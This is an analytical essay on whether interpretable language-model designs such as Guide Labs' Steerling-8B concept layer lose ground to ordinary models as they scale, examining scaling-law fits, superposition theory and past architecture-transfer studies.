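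The two kinds of model share only two budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Guide Labs' plots show higher losses for the concept models at both, but it doesn't publish the numbers. The exponents imply that the gap should narrow between these budgets by about 1 percentage point for autoregressive models and 2 points for diffusion models.

Guide Labs says on its website that the concept models follow the same slope as their baselines, with a small constant gap. The technical report instead uses "offset" for the change in the exponents, which is a change of slope. In both pairs, the intervals for the two exponents don't overlap, so the fits contradict the website's claim that the slopes are the same.

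The steeper slope can't continue indefinitely, though it looks like good news for interpretability. Suppose the autoregressive concept model's loss is 5% above its baseline's at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With these exponents, it would match the baseline at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and have a lower loss beyond that. There is no obvious reason for it to outperform the baseline, since the concept layer doesn't let the model compute anything that an ordinary one can't.

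The fitted floors have the same problem. They are supposed to represent the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for both models in a pair, yet adding concepts lowers the floor by about 0.7 nats in each pair. For autoregressive models, the intervals for the two floors don't overlap. The floors are therefore better understood as results of fitting curves over a narrow range than as estimates of how good each design can become.

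The diffusion results also depend on how the loss is estimated. Computing a diffusion model's exact loss is impractical, so researchers estimate an upper bound. Guide Labs tried four estimators on the same ordinary diffusion models and got exponents from −0.039 to −0.071 and floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. It used the same estimator for both models in the pair, which makes their comparison fairer, but the autoregressive comparison is still more reliable because its losses are exact.

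### A library too large for small models

Guide Labs accepts that the concept models' slopes are probably too steep and attributes this to the concept library, which contains the same 33,732 known concepts for models of every size. In the smallest models, the concept layer is far larger than the transformer, which raises their loss and makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is.

The layer's size grows in proportion to the network's width, while the size of the rest of the network grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. The last column of the table uses Guide Labs' formula for training compute.

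| Parameters without the concept layer | Layer's share of all parameters | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 191% |
| 198 million | 38% | 31% |
| 780 million | 18% | 14% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |
| Steerling-8B | about 4% | about 3% |

Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% at frontier scale. If the library stays the same size, this part of the interpretability overhead will almost certainly become negligible.

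But the extra compute explains only a small part of the change in slope. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size is about 300 million parameters at the smallest concept budget and 1.6 billion at the largest. Over that range the extra compute falls from about 24% to 10%, which should narrow the loss gap by less than 1 percentage point. The exponents imply that the gap narrows by about 3.5 points for autoregressive models and nearly 7 for diffusion models.

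The rest may come from small networks struggling to represent so many concepts, as Guide Labs suggests, or from errors in the fits. Training small models with a smaller library would help distinguish these explanations. A frontier developer might want a larger library, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. The layer's share would then fall more slowly, or at first not at all.

### Forecasting the large model

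Guide Labs also used the small models to forecast Steerling's loss at 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweeps. The actual loss was 2.72 nats. A curve with a floor predicted 2.61, which was 0.11 too low, and a power law without a floor predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 too low.

Both curves fit the small models, but the choice between them changed the error more than fourfold. The company had used simple power laws before. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) fitted them to three model sizes and described interpretability as a "fixed tax".

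Even the smaller error corresponds to a large difference in compute, because loss falls slowly near the floor. A rough calculation from the published fits suggests that Steerling reached the loss predicted for about a third of its actual compute. Some of the gap may be due to differences in training. Steerling's data included code, mathematics and synthetic text, while the small models used only real web text, and its schedule for hiding tokens also differed.

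The forecast also does not measure the gap to an ordinary model, since it covers only models with concepts. The 2.61 nats forecast for Steerling is below the floor of 2.66 fitted to ordinary diffusion models. Taken at face value, the two fits would have the strange implication that an 8-billion-parameter model with concepts beats an ordinary diffusion model of any size. The interval for that floor is wide enough to avoid this conclusion, but it is also too wide to establish parity.

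### Benchmarks without a control

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six other open models on seven benchmarks. Steerling averages 51.6 and the other models average 57.8, a deficit of 6.2 points, or 11%, in line with the company's figure of about 10%. The table separates the five general benchmarks from the two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | General average | Mathematics average | Overall average |
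|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores, and it trails both on the general tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% in the final stage of training, which used text chosen to improve mathematics and code. The lead is therefore probably due more to the data than to the architecture.

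Of the six models, LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling. It is also a diffusion model and is about the same size. It scores 10 points higher, but it used twice the compute and different training data, so Steerling's concepts may not account for the whole gap. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' own reports, so the testing conditions may differ as well.

An 8-billion-parameter diffusion model without concepts, trained on the same data, would answer the question much better. It would also take a lot of compute, since Steerling's main run occupied 320 Nvidia A100 chips for three weeks. Extending the ordinary models' sweeps to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the largest budget for concept models, would help too and take far less. Six runs at that budget would use about 2% of Steerling's compute and add a third budget at which both kinds of model have been trained, ten times larger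 than the second.

### Why the residual stayed

The residual is the most important qualification to the parity claim. Ismail and colleagues had described an earlier design without a residual, whose output depended only on known and discovered concepts. They reported that its benchmark scores nearly matched the baseline's. But one of their five benchmarks was WinoGrande, where small models tie because they all score at chance.

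Guide Labs later compared the two designs using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the loss was clearly higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, stopped at about 31% instead of 36%, so the model lost nearly half its margin over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this penalty, and because it didn't know how the penalty would change at larger sizes.

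This test comes closer than the sweeps to measuring how much performance a language model loses when it predicts entirely through concepts. The drop was large at the one size tested, and the scaling laws don't cover that design.

Steerling may still rely only a little on its residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), released with the model's weights, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. A model that has often trained without its residual might well perform nearly as well without it. But multiple-choice scores can stay steady even when a model's predictions get considerably worse, so the increase in loss, measured in nats, would be more informative.

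Guide Labs' main measure of reliance on concepts is the concepts' share of the output scores. It adds up the absolute sizes of the known, discovered and residual contributions to a token's score and calculates what fraction comes from the first two. For Steerling this is 87.6%. Using absolute sizes can overstate the concepts' importance. If known concepts add 10 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

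The measure also counts known and discovered concepts together, so a model could score well while making most of its predictions through the 101,196 concepts that nobody named in advance.

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output, and worries that training it to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This worry is too strong as stated, because the known concepts do contribute to the score and changing them changes the output. Leakage is the more serious possibility. Guide Labs acknowledges that its exact sums would not reveal leakage, and none of its four interpretability measures tests for it directly. A useful check would be to repeat the training with scrambled labels, much as researchers did with random words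 in image classifiers.

### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Guide Labs fitted curves to four measures of interpretability and reports that all four measures improve with compute. The table compares the forecasts from small models with Steerling's results.

| Measure | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
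| Share of output scores from concepts | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between concepts and their names, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The forecasts are fairly close, but the third is less accurate than it looks. The residual's forecast share of the output scores was 8.1%, but its actual share was 12.4%, about one and a half times as large. Results from the small models also aren't enough to tell where the concepts' share will level off. The interval for that limit runs from 86% to 100%, so Steerling could already be near it.

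The concept loss is hard to judge because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, assigning every concept the same tiny probability, regardless of the text, would give a loss of about 0.0023, hardly worse than Steerling's. Steerling also scores a passage with a concept higher than one without it 96.2% of the time, which is more convincing than its loss.

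The concept loss and the independence loss are also part of the training objective, so both should improve as models get better at their training tasks. The fourth measure is more informative because the main training run didn't optimise it directly. For this measure, a language model rates how well the tokens that each known concept promotes most strongly match that concept's name.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), published in August, separates the effects of model size and training data. It replaces compute in the fitted curve with both quantities:

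m = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

where m is one of the four measures, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and e is the value that the measure approaches. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and discovered concepts apart. More data mainly improved the match between concepts and their names.

These curves explain 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for compute alone. Some improvement was inevitable because the new formula has two more adjustable numbers. Still, the result suggests that two models with equal compute can differ systematically in interpretability. A forecast for a frontier model would need to specify its size and training data separately.

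All four measures concern the layer at the end of the network. They don't show whether the 32 transformer layers before it become easier or harder to understand, and Guide Labs explicitly doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Small-scale choices that failed

Guide Labs tested most of its design choices on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 30 billion tokens. Steerling's full run used roughly 200 times as much compute, and some of those choices failed at that scale.

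The schedule for hiding tokens was the most damaging. On average, it hid 20% of the tokens at the start of training and 80% at the end. In the small test, this gave a slightly lower loss than hiding a random share throughout. In the full run, scores on MMLU and WinoGrande began to fall around the midpoint, as the average share of hidden tokens passed 50%, and the MMLU score eventually fell about a quarter below its peak. The decline was hard to detect from the loss, which levelled off instead of rising.

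This failure had more to do with diffusion than with interpretability, but another involved the concepts themselves. In the last third of the run, known and discovered concepts began to encode overlapping information, a problem that had not appeared in the small test. Their dependence peaked at about 2.7, well above the forecast of 2.19. Guide Labs attributes this to heavy token masking combined with less frequent use of the true labels.

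Attempts to steer Steerling also often failed. Strengthening a concept inside the model should produce more text about it, but about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however much they were strengthened. Steering scored 1.02 on a combined measure of relevance and quality that runs from 0 to 2, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16.

Guide Labs repaired much of this in the final stage, which used 150 billion tokens. It went back to hiding a random share of tokens, also penalised overlap between the concepts and the residual, and trained the model to respond to steering. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the dependence fell to 1.55. The steering score rose to 1.15, about level with the earlier result for prompting.

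Some of the retained choices also reduced interpretability to save compute. Compressing the discovered concepts made their table about 15 times smaller without hurting performance, but in the small test it lowered the concepts' share of the output scores from about 90% to 80%.

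## Why the cost of a constraint might shrink or grow

The table orders the seven cases roughly by how much of the network the constraint covers. Prototype models and mixtures of experts have two rows each because their designs constrain different things, and SoLU appears with and without its added normalisation. The Dual-Stream Transformer and Oskin's logical models are missing because neither has results on how the interpretability cost changes with size. This cost is given as a multiple of a dense model's training compute, and most of the figures are rough conversions.

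| Design | What it constrains | Largest size tested | Interpretability cost | Trend with size | Remaining bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks for images | One layer near the output | 1.3 million images | No compute figure (about 9% more errors) | Flat | Extra information in concept scores |
| Steerling-8B | One layer before the output | 8 billion parameters | Unknown, no matching baseline | Gap narrows in the fits | Residual, extra information in scores |
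| PRISM | Last step before the output | 1.6 billion | Under 2 to about 5 | Unclear | Residual |
| Prototype Transformer | Attention in every layer | About 50 million | 1.7 to 2.0 | Slightly up | Unlabelled content of the channels |
| Ordinary mixtures of experts | Which MLPs run for each token | Frontier models | Below 1 | Saving grows | Not built to be readable |
| Monet | Every MLP | 4.1 billion | About 1.5 | No clear change | Attention, combinations of experts |
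| SoLU with normalisation | Every MLP | 50 billion | About 1.0 | Flat | Weak activations, attention |
| SoLU without normalisation | Every MLP | Not given | 1.4 to 2 | Up | Attention |
| ParityTransformer | Input to every MLP | 1.3 billion | 8 to 14 | Down, on weak evidence | Attention |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nearly every weight | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 | Not reported by size | Almost none |

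### Depth against cost

The table suggests that the penalty for readability grows the further it extends into the network. PRISM and Steerling-8B constrain only the end of the network and leave dozens of ordinary layers unread. OpenAI's sparse models constrain nearly every weight, and people can trace some of their mechanisms from input to output, but their penalty is by far the largest. The ParityTransformer falls between them in both depth of readability and size of penalty.

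The performance loss from a constraint seems to depend less on how many layers it touches than on how much useful information it actually blocks. SoLU changes every MLP with almost no loss, but only with normalisation, which restores the weak activations that the function was meant to suppress. Without normalisation, the same constraint on the same layers makes the model worse, and the loss grows with size. Similarly, removing the residual from a smaller version of Steerling made it clearly worse. Mixtures of experts also fit this explanation, since they save compute by limiting how much of the network runs, without restricting what any part may represent.

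The evidence for this is thin because the designs in the table come from different teams and differ in data, size and training. Comparisons within a single design are more reliable, but their results differ. Kerce and Fox's loss penalty rose from 3.3% to 7.9% when they removed mixing from the MLPs as well as from attention, whereas the loss stayed about the same when Mack and colleagues added bottlenecks before attention.

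### Superposition and the scaling law

The main theoretical reason to expect a lasting cost is that superposition is useful. If two features rarely occur together, one number can hold both, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a decoder with a ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly, while a linear decoder loses at least half the variation in each.

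Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this kind of sharing helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. Their toy model, built at MIT, compresses a long list x of feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wᵀ·x

y = ReLU(W·h + b)

Here m is the model's width, W and b are learned, and the loss is the squared difference between y and x. Most features are zero in any one example, and some occur much more often than others. The researchers control how much superposition develops by changing an optimiser setting that shrinks or grows the weights.

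With little superposition, the model represents roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as

1 / m^(α−1)

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. When many more than m directions share m dimensions, some pairs must overlap by at least about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m. In the toy model, this 1/m scaling held for several very different frequency distributions. The loss fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), only when feature frequencies fell steeply with rank (α above 1.5).

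Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the matching row of the output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91. A scaling law fitted to results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models implies an exponent of 0.88.

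These results are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output layer, and they note that the other layers should also contribute to the loss. An exponent near 1 could also have another cause, since a different toy model they cite predicts the same relation to width without relying on superposition. In real models, depth grows along with width, so the fit can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues expect depth to become more important above 70 billion parameters, because developers have mostly made larger models deeper. They varied superposition only in the toy model, whereas a direct test would train language models that differ in how much superposition they allow.

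### What a ban would cost in width

If the theory is right, banning superposition changes the slope of the scaling curve, which makes the cost grow with size. Suppose a model with superposition and a model without it start at the same loss. This favours the ban, since at equal width the toy models with more superposition had lower loss. The first model then becomes s times wider. For α between 1 and 1.5, its loss falls by a factor of s. To achieve the same reduction, the second model must become wider by a factor of

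s^(1/(α−1))

At an α of 1.5, the banned model has to become 16 times wider when the other model becomes 4 times wider. At 1.25, it has to become 256 times wider. For distributions steeper than 1.5, the required factor stays at s², so the banned model always has to widen by at least the square of the other model's factor, as long as features greatly outnumber dimensions.

Liu and colleagues measured an α close to 1 for tokens, where the power law for the banned model breaks down. Its loss is then proportional to ln(F/m), where F is the total number of features. Halving that loss requires a new width of

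m′ = √(m × F)

The next table applies this to a starting width of 4,096, the width of Steerling-8B. The smaller feature count is about the size of Steerling's vocabulary. The larger one is conservative by the standard of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), which suggests that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features.

| Loss to reach | Widening with superposition | Widening under a ban, 100,000 features | Widening under a ban, 100 million features |
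|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2× | 5× | 156× |
| One quarter | 4× | 11× | about 2,000× |
| One eighth | 8× | 16× | about 6,900× |

With 100 million features, the disadvantage of the ban grows throughout the table. With 100,000, it grows at first, then shrinks, and disappears at about 24 times the original width, where every feature has its own dimension. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the MIT researchers expect their power law to end at this same boundary. The theory can therefore predict a growing or a shrinking disadvantage, depending on how many features a model needs. Tokens are easy to count, but nobody knows the number of more abstract features.

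These multiples refer to width, not compute. In a dense network, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so a model 5 times wider has about 25 times as many weights. A network whose extra neurons have few connections can avoid most of that increase.

### Computing with overlapping features

The MIT model only stores features and reads them back. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, which is harder to do in superposition. A layer of n neurons can store a number of features exponential in n, because there are that many nearly perpendicular directions, but Adler and Shavit prove that it can compute far fewer.

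Their main example is a network that receives many yes-or-no features and must compute a given list of K pairs joined by "and". There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes about K log K bits, and the network's parameters have to contain those bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, each with a fixed number of bits. The number of features it can compute is therefore at most about

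n² / log n

The argument makes no assumption about the activation function, and it allows the network to be wrong on some inputs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It assigns each "and" a random set of neurons, sends both inputs to that set and subtracts 1, so that a neuron stays active only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap, but averaging over a whole set and rounding removes the interference. The network needs about √K × log K neurons for K features, instead of the K it would need without superposition.

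*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a different construction to show that a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, with extra layers that clean up errors before they accumulate. If superposition were banned, the network would have to be about √d times as wide. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 64 times at a width of 4,096 and 128 times at 16,384. At Adler and Shavit's limit, the multiple would be about d/log d, or roughly 340 and 1,170 at the same widths. The omitted constants make these numbers unreliable, but both results imply that the saving from superposition grows as layers get wider.

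However, banning superposition doesn't necessarily require more information in the weights. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on parameters applies whether or not a network uses superposition. A layer with one neuron per "and" needs only two incoming weights per neuron. If there are about as many inputs as outputs, recording which inputs those weights come from takes about 2 log K bits per neuron, so the total is again proportional to K log K. For this task, a very wide layer with few connections can do the same computation with about as many bits as a narrow, dense one.

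This fits OpenAI's finding that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and more interpretable. It also suggests that much of the 100- to 1,000-fold compute overhead comes from inefficient hardware use and training methods, not only from the loss of superposition.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that features are binary and that only a few are active at once. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active features, so superposition would save far fewer neurons in a model that uses many features for each token. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether even a significant fraction of real features is sparse. Adler and Shavit's strongest bounds also require the outputs in a fixed order, which makes the task harder than some real tasks.

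The proofs show what weights can do, but training may not find such weights. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small trained networks using their method, which gives each output its own set of neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that even random networks are likely to compute many pairs at once. But the toy model in *Compressed Computation* (2025) doesn't approach the theoretical limits, because it has plenty of parameters and restricts only the number of neurons.

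### Overheads that shrink

The simplest argument for a shrinking cost is that some readable parts grow more slowly than the network, including Guide Labs' concept layer and the ParityTransformer's search for active features. If a concept layer holds k concepts in a transformer with L layers of width d, its relative size is proportional to

k / (L × d)

With a fixed k, this falls as the model gets wider or deeper.

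The argument fails if the number of concepts, k, has to grow with the model. A million concepts stored as full vectors would add about 4 billion parameters to Steerling, half its present size. If k kept pace with the number of features a layer can compute, which is nearly d², the concept layer's size relative to the rest of the model would grow in proportion to d/L. That ratio rises when models widen faster than they deepen. Compression can shrink the concept layer, but in Guide Labs' small test it also reduced how much of the output came from concepts.

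A concept layer can make a model's predictions worse even if it takes no compute to run. In PRISM, nearly all of this harm comes from the extra training losses, and there is no general reason for their effect to shrink as the model grows.

The other argument is that a wider network has room for more features. If the number of useful features is fixed, a wide enough network can give each one its own direction, and a ban on superposition stops mattering. Gao and colleagues suggest that some concepts in their sparse models remain spread over several neurons because the models are only thousands of neurons wide, and that widths in the millions, as in large sparse autoencoders, might separate them. But they also consider the possibility that a little superposition among small groups of neurons is always advantageous.

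Larger models probably use more features, too. Cammarata's larger image models had separate neurons for kinds of car that shared one neuron in smaller models. In inneratom-ai's measurements of Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed per token rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number available rose 36-fold. That gives the argument some support. But these were ordinary dense models, and a count of neurons isn't a count of features, so the result doesn't show that a constrained model would catch up with an unconstrained one.

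Mixtures of experts offer another way to make wide models practical, because they run only part of the network for each token. Their advantage over dense models seems to grow with compute. Gao and colleagues propose combining experts with sparse weights, partly for efficiency and partly because a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token may have less need to compute in superposition. If this worked, it would remove some of the inefficiency that now makes sparse models impractical, but they haven't tested it at scale.

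### Which results favour which theory

SoLU without normalisation is the best evidence in the table for a growing penalty, because it directly discourages superposition. Its penalty rose by much less than the width multiples derived above, probably because SoLU only discourages superposition and doesn't prevent it. The penalty could also have risen because SoLU suppresses readable neurons when several are active together.

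The Prototype Transformer's performance penalty also grew slightly with model size, but for a different reason. Its channels limit how much information can pass between positions in the text, though that information can still be in superposition. The increase is better evidence that this limit can hurt performance more as a model learns to use more context, but two model sizes are too few to establish even that.

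Theories of superposition are also of little help with concept layers and the ParityTransformer, because these designs allow superposition. Steerling has almost 135,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Mack and colleagues chose overlapping directions on purpose and limited how many can be active at once. For these designs, we need to know whether a fixed number of active features is still enough in larger models.

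The ParityTransformer's extra time per token roughly halved when the width doubled, which supports the theory of shrinking overheads. Steerling's falling share of parameters also supports it, but that fall follows from arithmetic and would happen even if the concepts made predictions worse. The narrowing loss gap in Guide Labs' fits would be stronger evidence if the two kinds of model shared more than two compute budgets. Mixtures of experts show that a structural constraint can become more advantageous with scale, but they don't show that a constraint on meaning can.

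The remaining results can't distinguish the theories. PRISM's settings changed at its largest size, Monet covers a narrow range of sizes, and OpenAI hasn't published how much performance its sparse models lose at each size. Image bottlenecks leave the backbone unchanged, so their flat trend is weak evidence about the effect of constraining the computation inside it. SoLU with normalisation covers the widest range of sizes and has the most precise comparison, but its bypass lets the model keep using superposition, so both theories would predict the equal losses that Elhage and colleagues found.

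## What it takes to extrapolate a parity claim

Researchers regularly propose new architectures and optimizers for language models based on small experiments. Other teams have tested many of these proposals at larger sizes or against better baselines, and most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. A few held up well enough for frontier developers to adopt them. Parity claims for interpretable designs are based on the same kind of experiment, so they can fail in the same ways.

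### Architecture changes that did not transfer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one Google codebase. They used the same training settings for all of them and kept either the parameter count or the operation count close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase.

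Poor implementation or tuning could have caused some of these failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. Some simple changes did transfer. SwiGLU, a different activation function, lowered the baseline's final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no slowdown, and is now standard in open language models.

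In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the losses of three of them, with the ordinary transformer's parameter count at each size.

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16M) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Small (60M) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
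| Base (223M) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large (738M) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| XL (2.9B) | 1.49 | 1.55 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, led at the smallest size and trailed at every other. Performer's loss was 17% above the ordinary transformer's at the smallest size tested and 34% above at the largest. Like the Prototype Transformer, Performer replaces attention with a method whose compute grows linearly with text length.

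Poor results at larger sizes can also be misleading. In the same study, the largest Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had a higher loss than a version with about an eighth of its parameters. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it badly, and mixtures of experts are now common in frontier models.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated Narang's exercise with newer proposals. The team compared 19 changes with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, using the same data, compute and settings, and judged the models by their average score on 12 benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two changes beat the baseline, and five were clearly worse. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

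The direction of an effect was more reliable than its size. Training runs for seven promising changes finished at 3 billion parameters, and all seven changes still beat the baseline, although they ranked in a different order.

### The disputed speed-up from Muon

Claims about optimizers are a useful comparison because they can also be expressed as a multiple of compute. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and developers of alternatives have often reported that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

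Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many comparisons of new optimizers with AdamW used a weak baseline. In one widely copied setup, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned eleven optimizers carefully, the best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

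Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute such declines to poor settings for the larger models. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for each size, but the advantage quickly vanished when the adjustment was incorrect. A modified Muon in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) kept a 20% to 30% speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

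Developers have since used Muon to train very large models, including Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 (*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026). DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cites faster convergence and more stable training. The small-scale claim was therefore broadly right, even though a careful study had found the advantage disappearing. Likewise, an interpretable design that falls behind as it grows may need different settings, and one that keeps up may have been compared with a badly tuned baseline.

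### Advantages that grow with compute

Some differences between architectures change with scale. By one estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small transformers and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Most of the innovations they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

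The main exception was the transformer itself. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text explained 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

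Anyone who compared the two designs only at the smallest budgets would have greatly underestimated the LSTM's eventual disadvantage. The 88% figure is itself a long extrapolation, because the experiments covered models of at most 29 million parameters. But the risk of such an underestimate seems greatest for interpretable designs that, like the LSTM, restrict how information travels through the text.

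*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible explanation for Gundlach's result: developers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they were scaling up at the time. If so, the dense transformer has benefited from years of selection that no interpretable design has had, and similar effort on interpretable designs might close some of the present performance gap.

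### How a small error in the slope grows

Suppose a constrained model and its baseline have equal losses at some reference budget, and the baseline's loss then falls with an exponent of 0.060. If compute grows by a factor of R, the baseline's loss falls by a factor of R^0.060. A constrained model with exponent c needs R^(0.060/c) times the reference budget to achieve the same reduction. Its interpretability cost is therefore

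cost = R^(0.060/c − 1)

| Growth in compute | Cost if c = 0.058 | Cost if c = 0.050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.6 | 16 |

At ten times the reference budget, the loss gap is 0.5% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. Ordinary variation between runs can hide the smaller gap. When Narang and colleagues trained their baseline five times with different seeds, the losses had a mean of 2.182 and a standard deviation of 0.005. If a study with that much noise trains each design once at each of two budgets a factor of ten apart, the estimated difference between the exponents has a standard error of about 0.002, which is as large as the difference between 0.060 and 0.058.

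A study that found identical exponents under these conditions could not rule out true values of c from about 0.056 to 0.064. After a millionfold increase in compute, the interpretable model could therefore need anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 times the baseline's compute to match its performance. Setting the two budgets a factor of 1,000 apart would reduce the standard error to about 0.0007.

These figures assume a power law without a floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to independent samples of 128 training runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, comparing two designs amounts to comparing their floors.

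Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared transformers that normalise before each sublayer (pre-norm) with ones that normalise after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, post-norm eventually came out ahead on the fitted curves, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. The same doubt applies to Guide Labs' fits, in which adding concepts lowers the floor.

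The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to 221 models of up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the losses of larger models. The predictions were off by an average of 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a curved alternative. At a scaling exponent of 0.060, these errors are equivalent to changes of about 25% and 14% in training compute.

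Long extrapolations can still be accurate. Marin, a project that trains open language models, fitted a scaling law to small models and recorded its forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. An error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to only about 3% of compute. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that Marin also recorded a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, and that the model did slightly better. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law whose predictions for five larger models were accurate to within 0.7%, at up to 113 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. Guide Labs' forecast for Steerling-8B extrapolated about as far as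 Marin's and was off by 4%.

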